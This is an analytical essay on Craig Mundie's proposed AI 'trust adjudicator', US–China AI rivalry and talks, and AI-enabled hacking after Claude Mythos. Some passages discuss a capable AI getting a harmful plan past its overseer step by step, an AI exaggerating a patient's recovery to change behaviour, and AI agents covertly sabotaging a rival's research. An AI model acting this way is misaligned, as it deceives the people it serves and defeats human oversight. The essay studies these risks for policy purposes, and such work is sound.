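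Friedman's main example is a hip replacement. Suppose the best one in the world is Chinese and contains Chinese AI, which keeps learning about the patient's body and adjusts the joint as the patient moves. Friedman would refuse it unless China and the United States had agreed on a common ethical design for such devices. He does not follow the hip through Mundie's mechanism, but it would work roughly like this:

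1. Each country appoints people to enter its rules on its own page of what Mundie calls a "giant curated wiki". They do not negotiate with any other country. The American page would include the law on medical devices and health records.
2. The adjudicator applies the rules of the place where the AI is operating. For a patient in Ohio it uses the American page, although a Chinese company made the hip.
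3. The adjudicator receives the same inputs as the AI, such as sensor readings of the patient's walk, along with whatever the AI is attempting to do.
4. It checks the attempt against written law. Loosening the joint for a staircase is legal, so the adjudicator signs the command and the joint moves. If the AI tries to send the patient's movements to China in breach of American privacy law, the adjudicator withholds its signature and the data stays where it is.
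5. Where there is no written law, the adjudicator relies on doxa. The AI might discover that patients exercise more when it exaggerates their recovery. If no law prohibited this, the adjudicator would have to judge it by a norm such as honesty.

The hip example also shows that blocking a command is not always safe. A patient halfway down a staircase could fall if the adjudicator blocked a command to the joint. Each kind of device would therefore need a fallback for blocked commands, and the adjudicator would have to decide in a fraction of a second.

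### The fables experiment and the Stanford initiative

The only reported test of any part of this plan concerns doxa. Friedman writes that around March 2025 Mundie and several collaborators trained a large language model on 200 fables from two countries to teach it simple moral reasoning, much as parents teach a small child who knows nothing about law. Mundie said the experiment was small but showed promise.

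The column gives too little detail to judge that promise. Friedman does not name the countries or the model, describe the training, or say how anyone measured the result. Mundie does not appear to have published the experiment elsewhere. A comparison is especially important because large language models have usually been trained on many fables already and can state the moral of most of them. A useful test would give new dilemmas to the model before and after the training, and to a second model trained on 200 ordinary stories. It would also check whether people in each of the two countries agreed with the answers.

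Mundie and Friedman discussed the proposal at Stanford University on January 20, 2026, with John Hennessy, a former Stanford president. The hosts were Stanford's institutes for human-centered AI and international studies, its data science programme and the Starling Lab, which works on proving that digital records are authentic. The Internet Society's *Entering a New Era of Human Civilization* (2026) describes Mundie and Friedman's "technical and normative framework" as part of a new initiative involving several Stanford departments to research ways of establishing trust in AI.

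The initiative does not appear to have published a design, prototype or test results since then. Starling Lab's *Thomas Friedman and Craig Mundie on AI* (2026), a report on the evening by one of the hosts, moves on to the lab's own work, which uses cryptography to seal a photograph or document when someone creates it. That technique could help with the signatures in Mundie's plan by letting a device verify that an approval came from the adjudicator, but it could not show that the adjudicator was right to approve.

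### Who would check the adjudicator?

An AI adjudicator could have the same faults as the systems it supervises. A simple adjudicator would be easier to inspect, but a more intelligent system might get a harmful plan past it in steps that each looked harmless. An adjudicator capable of understanding the whole plan would be about as hard to verify as the system it was checking.

At Oxford, the neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield pointed out that in the history of AI, reliability has tended to lag behind power and catch up later. Lang reports that he wondered what damage a superintelligent machine might do in the meantime, even with an architecture of trust in place. Summerfield also doubted that systems like ChatGPT would soon lead to machines far more intelligent than people. Mundie answered that some models could already make accurate medical diagnoses from brief descriptions of symptoms.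 The mathematical proofs that AI produced in 2026 have greatly strengthened Mundie's side of that argument, and they make the question of what damage AI might do before reliability catches up more urgent.

Mundie has given two partial answers to the problem of oversight. He told Thoman that he could see ways to build special AI systems "very, very focused on protecting human civilization". At Oxford, he complained that people tolerate frequent human errors, such as those of drivers, but expect AI to be infallible. His complaint is reasonable for average performance, but drivers mostly make their mistakes separately, while the same adjudicator in every device could make the same mistake everywhere at once.

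Philipp Koralus, who hosted the Oxford event, had a related concern. He argued that collective intelligence comes from many independent people adapting to their surroundings, and that giving everyone personal AI advisers would be better than relying on a single AI philosopher-king. Mundie replied that his architecture would allow many competing developers, so one dominant AI was unlikely. But he has since described the adjudicator as "one mechanism" that countries would build collectively, and competition among the models inside the wrapper would not correct an error in the wrapper.

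### Turning norms into decisions

Summerfield's deepest objection was that human values grow out of human instincts, senses and relationships, which a machine does not have. Mundie responded with doxa. That answer specifies what the machine should follow but not how it would recognise it. In Lang's summary, Mundie's doxa are "ineffable", and if people cannot put them into words, they cannot write them in a wiki. The adjudicator would then have to learn them from examples, which is presumably why Mundie experimented with fables.

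A fable usually teaches one virtue at a time, but the difficult cases are those in which two virtues conflict. Friedman's list of norms includes both honesty and respect for life. These conflict if a violent man asks a home assistant where his wife has gone, and it would be wrong for the assistant to follow the cherry tree story and tell him the truth.

Mundie's idea of doxa has also been inconsistent. *An Interview with Craig Mundie* (Mundie, 2025), published in June, proposes in its abstract that an AI governance system should judge behaviour by positive law, natural law and doxa. Positive law is what governments enact, natural law is what is supposedly right everywhere, and doxa are a culture's own norms. By September, natural law had dropped out, and Friedman described doxa as "universal" principles while also defining them as a community's beliefs. One list would serve every country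 if doxa are universal, but if they are local, each country has to supply its own, and Chinese and American adjudicators could reach opposite decisions about the same case.

### Conflicting and repressive laws

Letting each country set its own laws makes the plan much easier to negotiate. Friedman says that asking China to adopt American laws, or the reverse, "would never work". His examples of written law are those against theft, murder and fraud, which every major economy prohibits.

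But a government that bans criticism of its leaders could enter the ban on its page, and the adjudicator in every phone and computer would then block the criticism before anyone could read it. Censors today have to find forbidden words after someone has written them, and they miss many. Because written law takes priority over doxa in Mundie's scheme, a norm such as fairness could not overrule the ban. Natural law might have done so if it had remained in the plan with priority over statutes. Members could also agree on a minimum standard of rights, but that would require the negotiation that the wiki is supposed to avoid.

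Borders cause a further problem, because the Ohio patient may fly to Shanghai and the hip may send data through servers in a third country. Mundie says the AI should follow the rules of the "virtual sovereign environment" in which it operates, but an exchange between two countries takes place in both. He told Thoman that reconciling different societies' rules is a "complex, high-dimensional problem" of the kind that AI handles better than people. AI could find conflicts among thousands of regulations, but it cannot satisfy both a country that requires a company to hand over data and one that forbids it.

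### Open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and modify it. A wrapper around such a model is separate software, so the user can leave it out. When Koralus raised open-source AI at Oxford, Mundie accepted that it had a place in his plan but said it would need some policing through technical controls. Lang does not report what those controls would be. One possible method is to use chips that block unsigned software, but governments would then need to control the world's chip supply.

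The trusted zone does give manufacturers an incentive to include the adjudicator. A company that wanted to sell artificial hips in America would include it, just as it now meets other safety standards. A terrorist or a fraudster does not need access to the market in the same way. Friedman worries about these people, and warns that someone could use an open-source model to poison a region's seeds. Mundie's 2014 data wrapper had the same weakness against criminals.

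### Why would rivals trust shared code?

American and Chinese engineers would each have reason to look for back doors in an adjudicator that the other side had helped write. Both could read the source code, but they would also need proof, after every update, that the chip in a particular hip implant was running that code and not an altered version. Arms inspectors had an easier task because they could count missiles. Friedman concedes that the whole project may be impossible.

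Mundie defends the attempt by pointing to the alternative. He told Business Insider that countries may either converge on shared architectures of trust or drift into a world of walled-off systems. Other writers see possibilities in between. Singer (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China Don’t Need an AI Grand Bargain* that the United States and China can cooperate without trust or consensus. In *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, Thorbecke (2026) says it would be enough for each side to see what the other fears and what it is doing about it. Thorbecke also notes that a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster has warned that safety talks could be another attempt to contain the country's technology. An adjudicator that decided who could trade with whom would invite the same suspicion.

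Work on the narrower problem of AI agents in trade and finance has moved faster. In *Trusted AI*, the computer scientist Pentland (2026) reported in July that he had joined academics from Stanford, Berkeley and MIT who were filling in the details of a recent US–China agreement on these agents. The aim is a technical architecture that works across both countries' systems and keeps the agents trustworthy, so that large numbers of them do not set off bank runs or price wars. Pentland does not mention Mundie or the adjudicator. He says aligning AI with different cultures is harder and moving more slowly, whereas trade and finance have centuries of international practice and broad agreement on how they should work. A payment system can therefore start with rules that banks in both countries already follow, which is much easier than teaching a machine doxa.

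## War, rivalry with China and AI-enabled hacking, 2024–2026

The trust adjudicator would require the United States and China to build something together. *War and Peace in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a November 2024 *Foreign Affairs* essay by Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie, had already given reasons to expect a race instead. The essay shares its main argument with the Security chapter of *Genesis*.

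### The AI security dilemma

In a security dilemma, each side's steps to protect itself make the other feel less safe, so both escalate. Kissinger and his co-authors expect an extreme security dilemma if any state comes close to superintelligence, a hypothetical AI more intelligent than any human. A state that had one might first want to stop anyone else from getting one, and it would assume that its rival was thinking the same way. It could act without going to war, perhaps by using an AI agent to secretly sabotage the rival's research, much as the computer worm Stuxnet is thought to have ruined a fifth of Iran's uranium centrifuges. The agent might also flood the rival's media with disinformation to turn the public against AI.

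States would also struggle to tell who was ahead. Intelligence is hard to measure, and a large model may not beat many small ones working together. A lead in one ability is weak evidence of a lead in others, and a sudden breakthrough could reverse the order. Governments and companies might stop publishing research, or publish false results to mislead competitors. Secrecy can also alarm a rival without hiding much from it. The essay recalls Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist who noticed in 1942 that American and British scientists had stopped publishing papers on atomic fission, and correctly concluded that the United States was building a bomb.

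The essay argues that leaders who cannot trust their information will assume the worst and "prioritize speed and secrecy over safety". Some behaviour in 2026 does not fit this argument. In September, Sam Altman told the UN Security Council that OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). But a company that slows down for a few weeks risks less than a government that believes its survival is at stake.

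### When dialogue can help

Whether talks can stop such a race depends on what a state would gain by racing alone. The following game is an invented illustration, not one from the essay. Each of two states chooses to be careful or to race, and the table gives the first state's payoff.

| | Rival is careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State is careful** | 4 | 0 |
| **State races** | 3 | 2 |

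Suppose the first state thinks its rival will be careful with probability *p*. Its expected payoff is then 4*p* if it is careful and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, if it races. Being careful is better only if 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, which means *p* must be above 2/3.

Suppose each state thinks the other is equally likely to be careful or to race. Being careful then yields 2 on average and racing yields 2.5, so both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 4 each by being careful. If talks raise *p*, the probability each assigns to the other being careful, to 0.8, being careful yields 3.2 and racing 2.8, and both can safely slow down. Game theorists call this a stag hunt.

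If racing alone earns 5 instead of 3, racing earns 2 + 3*p* on average, and care would earn more only if *p* were greater than 2, which is impossible for a probability. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and reassurance cannot solve it, because racing earns more whatever the rival does (5 instead of 4 if the rival is careful, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races). The states would have to change the payoffs, for example with inspections and a penalty large enough to reduce the 5 to less than 4.

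The essay supports both versions. If the first state to reach superintelligence could permanently block everyone else, racing alone would be worth a great deal. But Kissinger and his co-authors also write that any advantage "as ordinarily calculated may be illusory", and a lead that nobody can measure or count on keeping is worth less. Persuading leaders of this second point might improve safety as much as persuading them that the other side is careful.

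*Genesis* proposes two measures that go beyond talks. According to Reiss, one is an international body that would license AI production facilities, refine datasets and regulate how the systems operate. The other is a protocol for the United States and China to manage AI's dangers jointly. Reiss asked how the international body would punish violators, and whether it would have to share AI's benefits with governments that wanted to use them for repression. He also doubted that other countries would accept a permanently subordinate position under a US–China arrangement.

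### AI as soldier and mediator

Kissinger and his co-authors expect AI to make weapons faster and more precise. Swarms of drones could split up and regroup, and data centers could become more important targets than territory. If machines did most of the fighting, wars might kill fewer people and still be decisive. But human armies usually stop fighting when the pain becomes intolerable, and machines don't feel pain. The essay compares such a machine to a chess program that isn't programmed to recognize the end of the game and could play on to the last pawn.

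The essay also expresses the hope that AI could help make peace. It might find settlements that human negotiators had missed, and states might accept an impartial machine as a divorcing couple accepts a mediator. But a couple can choose someone who has no stake in the outcome, while the most capable AI systems come from companies in the two countries most likely to need mediation. The essay itself warns that AI could manipulate people and fabricate evidence, which gives each side a reason to distrust a system that the other has built or modified. An AI mediator that only suggested terms would be safer than one that could impose them, since both governments could examine the terms and refuse.

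### The Track Two dialogue

Mundie has tried to reduce this distrust in person. He and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, co-chaired the American side of a Track Two dialogue on AI, in which experts and former officials talk privately but cannot bind their governments. The Chinese host was the Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs (CPIFA), whose president, Wang Chao, led the Chinese side.

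Kissinger's part in starting the dialogue is uncertain. Reiss writes that Kissinger devoted his last years to getting the United States and China to negotiate on AI. In *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), Kissinger and the political scientist Graham Allison urged the American and Chinese presidents to discuss AI at length, face to face. But CPIFA's published notices do not mention Kissinger.

The earlier of these notices, which CPIFA published in September 2024, covers a video meeting on August 7. A first meeting must have taken place before then, but CPIFA gives no date for it. The only Chinese participant it names besides Wang is Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to the United States.

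The third meeting, also by video, took place on February 28, 2025. CPIFA's notice of March 2025 lists a stronger technical group, including Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Liang Zhixiang, a senior vice president of Baidu. CPIFA describes the Americans other than Mundie and Summers only as a "rotating set of leaders" from government and industry. The participants discussed current risks in AI governance and recommendations for dealing with them. CPIFA did not publish the recommendations, and reported only that both sides thought the subject important and were willing to continue. It does not appear to have announced a fourth meeting.

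Too little is known about these meetings to tell what they achieved, but participants in similar talks have described some results. Sarah Beran, who was the top China official on President Biden's National Security Council, told John Ruwitch for NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) that after China cut off direct military talks in 2022, American officials used Track Two meetings to float ideas about how to resume them, and then negotiated through formal channels. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, said years of private dialogue had made possible the 2024 agreement that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

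Beran's account is more convincing than Shanahan's because she was in the government that used the talks. Shanahan was describing the effect of discussions he had joined, and participants have an interest in saying that their meetings matter. The research group Brookings, which has run another series with Tsinghua University since 2019, claims less for its own meetings. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) credits "mutual interest, not mutual trust" with keeping them going. Tech Policy Press reports that the series helped prepare the first official AI talks in 2024.

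Scott Kennedy, a China specialist who takes part in one such private dialogue, told NPR that participants can use these talks to explain each side's likely reactions and buy time, but that the talks cannot replace political leadership. American officials have concentrated on hacking and loss of control over AI, while Chinese officials have concentrated on the stability of their government and on making their own hardware. In the game above, a private dialogue can raise *p*, but only governments can change the payoffs.

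### Mythos and the limits of deterrence

By 2026 Mundie was arguing that AI-enabled hacking gave the two governments a more immediate reason to cooperate. On April 7 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that had found thousands of serious software flaws within a month, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave the model to only about 40 companies, so that they could repair their software before criminals had a similar tool. In his column *Anthropic has released a new AI model, Claude Mythos Preview*, Friedman (2026) quotes Mundie, whom he calls his technology tutor, as predicting "the complete democratisation of cyberattack capabilities".

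Mundie explained the connection with deterrence a month later in another Friedman column, *The U.S. and China Have a Common Foe* (The New York Times, 2026). The two countries had spied on each other and planted malware in each other's networks for years, but each knew that if it cut off the other's electricity, the other could do the same. "They had recreated mutually assured destruction," he said, referring to the nuclear standoff in which either side, if attacked, could destroy the other.

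This restraint depends on knowing who attacked and on the attacker having something to lose. A small criminal group may be impossible to identify, and it has no power grid to threaten. If AI agents let such a group do what once took a government agency, retaliation will not deter it. Mundie concluded that the United States and China should cooperate "if only on this narrow issue", as they had once cooperated against the Soviet Union. Friedman proposed bringing in seven AI companies as well, from Anthropic to DeepSeek.

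The comparison with the Soviet Union is weak in one respect, because neither the United States nor China wanted the Soviet Union to grow stronger, but both want better hacking tools for their own spies. A government that uses AI to find a software flaw may prefer to keep it secret and exploit it, which leaves everyone else exposed to criminals who find the same flaw.

Independent tests support much of what Mundie said about the technology. *Anthropics Mythos AI heralds a new era of cybersecurity* (2026) recounts the results that the British government's AI Security Institute published on April 13. Of the models the institute tested, only Mythos took over an entire simulated company network. The attack had 32 steps, and the institute estimated that it would take a highly skilled person 20 hours.

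According to Schneier on Security's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (2026), the institute soon found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already on general release, was comparable to Mythos in capability. The security company AISLE also reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller, cheaper models. But Fortune (2026) noted that AISLE's researchers already knew where to look, whereas Anthropic seems to have had Mythos search whole programs. Searching millions of lines of code is a large part of the work, so AISLE's result does not show that a novice with a free model could match Mythos.

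CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* argues that fear of AI discovering new flaws distracts from a more ordinary problem, which is that AI is making existing attack methods faster, cheaper and available to more people. It cites a report by the security company CrowdStrike that attacks by adversaries using AI rose 89 percent from 2024 to 2025. This supports Mundie's view that small attackers are gaining power, but it suggests that defenders should worry about stolen passwords and convincing fake emails as much as about undiscovered flaws.

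### Mundie's three steps

In the April column Mundie said that governments and AI companies urgently needed to do three things:

1. Control the release of the new models, so that only the most responsible governments and companies get them.
2. Use the time this buys to give defenders the tools to find and fix the flaws in important software before hackers catch up.
3. Work with China and other responsible countries to build protected spaces within the main public and private networks, and move critical services into them.

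The first step has partly happened, although not as Mundie described it. Nolan (2026) reported in *Microsoft’s Brad Smith on U.S. AI policy* that the Trump administration had restricted access to two leading models, and that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had complained of "regulation without transparent or complete rules". By November access was much wider. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic announced two versions of the same model. Fable is generally available, with strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Anthropic therefore now relies more on limiting what the public can do with the model than on withholding it.

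Safeguards can also hinder defenders. Clement Delangue, the head of the AI company Hugging Face, told the UN Security Council that his staff had tried to use closed American models to fight off an attack, but the models' safeguards blocked them. They used an open model from China instead. Delangue's company distributes open models, so he has a commercial interest in the story. But Roytburg notes that the attack had come from OpenAI's models. A plan that gives powerful systems only to responsible companies offers little protection when a system escapes such a company's control.

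Progress on the second step has been very uneven. Researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security company VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026).

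Elsewhere, repairs have lagged far behind discoveries. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes VulnCheck's review of the public record of flaws that Anthropic's AI had found. The review counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so only about 4 percent of the total had a recorded fix. Some maintainers may have made repairs without updating the record, but many are volunteers, and faster discovery does not give them more time for repairs. Even a finished repair protects only the customers who install it, as Microsoft learned from the computer worms of the early 2000s.

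Attackers have exploited a steady share of the recorded flaws, about 1.4 percent. This is evidence against the sudden catastrophe Friedman imagined in April, when he joked about children taking down the power grid after school. But the same share of twice as many flaws means twice as many exploited, or roughly 1,400 in 2026. These figures exclude undetected attacks.

The *Foreign Affairs* essay suggested that AI could allow defence to match offence in cyberspace. So far this looks plausible for a company with Microsoft's money and staff, but much less so for a small software project or a hospital running old equipment.

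Mundie's third step is the least developed. He does not appear to have published a design for the protected spaces, and the column does not explain who would decide which companies and governments could enter. Moving a telephone network or a bank's old software would be slow and expensive, and a space that held many countries' critical services would be a very attractive target. In 2010 Mundie had likened firewalls to moated castles. The new spaces would need to offer more protection than that, for example by continually checking the programs and users inside.

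### Friedman's reliance on Mundie

The security blog flyingpenguin attacked the April column in a post titled *Existential AI Threat Friedman Warns About is Craig Mundie*. It argued that Friedman relies on a single adviser to understand technology and so cannot tell when that adviser is wrong. It also listed Mundie's commercial failures, including Windows CE, WebTV and the bankruptcy of Alliant, and asked why anyone should trust his judgment about AI.

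The complaint about sourcing is largely fair. Friedman quoted Anthropic and mentioned unnamed technologists, but Mundie was the only independent expert he named, and he presented his and Mundie's conclusions as a shared view. The British test results came out too late for the April column, but Friedman could have used them in May and did not. He did not mention in either column that other specialists thought Mythos less exceptional.

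Mundie's product record is a weaker objection. It justifies caution about his forecasts of when a technology will arrive or who will adopt it. It has no bearing on whether Mythos can take over a network, which the AI Security Institute tested itself, or on whether a threat of retaliation can deter a group that nobody can identify. The list also leaves out Trustworthy Computing, the part of Mundie's career closest to the column's subject.

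flyingpenguin found it contradictory to propose cooperation with China while the United States was restricting exports of chips to it. Rivals can cooperate on a shared danger and compete on everything else, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they limited nuclear weapons. The chip controls do make cooperation harder, because they feed the suspicion in China that safety talks are a form of containment.

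### The official talks

The two governments had already held talks on AI in Geneva on May 14, 2024 (Xu and Sun, 2024). Two years later, after President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Beijing, China's foreign ministry announced that the leaders had agreed to start a new intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted the talks to stop powerful models from spreading to "non-state actors", the newsletter AI Safety in China reported.

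Bessent's aim is close to what Mundie had urged in the weeks before the summit, but no public evidence shows that Mundie influenced it. Others were making a similar case. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington research institute, argued just before the summit that Chinese models would probably soon have the same hacking abilities as American ones and pose the same risks.

Few details of the talks had emerged by July, when *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported the views of former American officials. Jeannette Chu, a former export control official at the US embassy in Beijing, valued the talks as a way to learn about China's successes and failures in AI and any weaknesses the United States might exploit. Chinese officials presumably see the same opportunity, so both sides have reason to attend but disclose very little.

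On September 20 Bessent met Chinese officials in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that threatened national security. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the proposal left out export controls on chips. China's commerce ministry called the discussion the countries' first dialogue on AI under their economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Some headlines made the broader claim that it was the first AI dialogue of any kind.

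Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week. Trump wrote beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Xi said that AI must always remain under human control. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, but a November report, *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), says that the two presidents agreed on the alert system there.

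Bessent said on November 10 that the next summit, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The two governments had also agreed to set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. The channel could keep one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, if the other is willing to admit the accident quickly. It would do little to stop a criminal group using a downloaded model, because both governments may be unaware of the group until it attacks.
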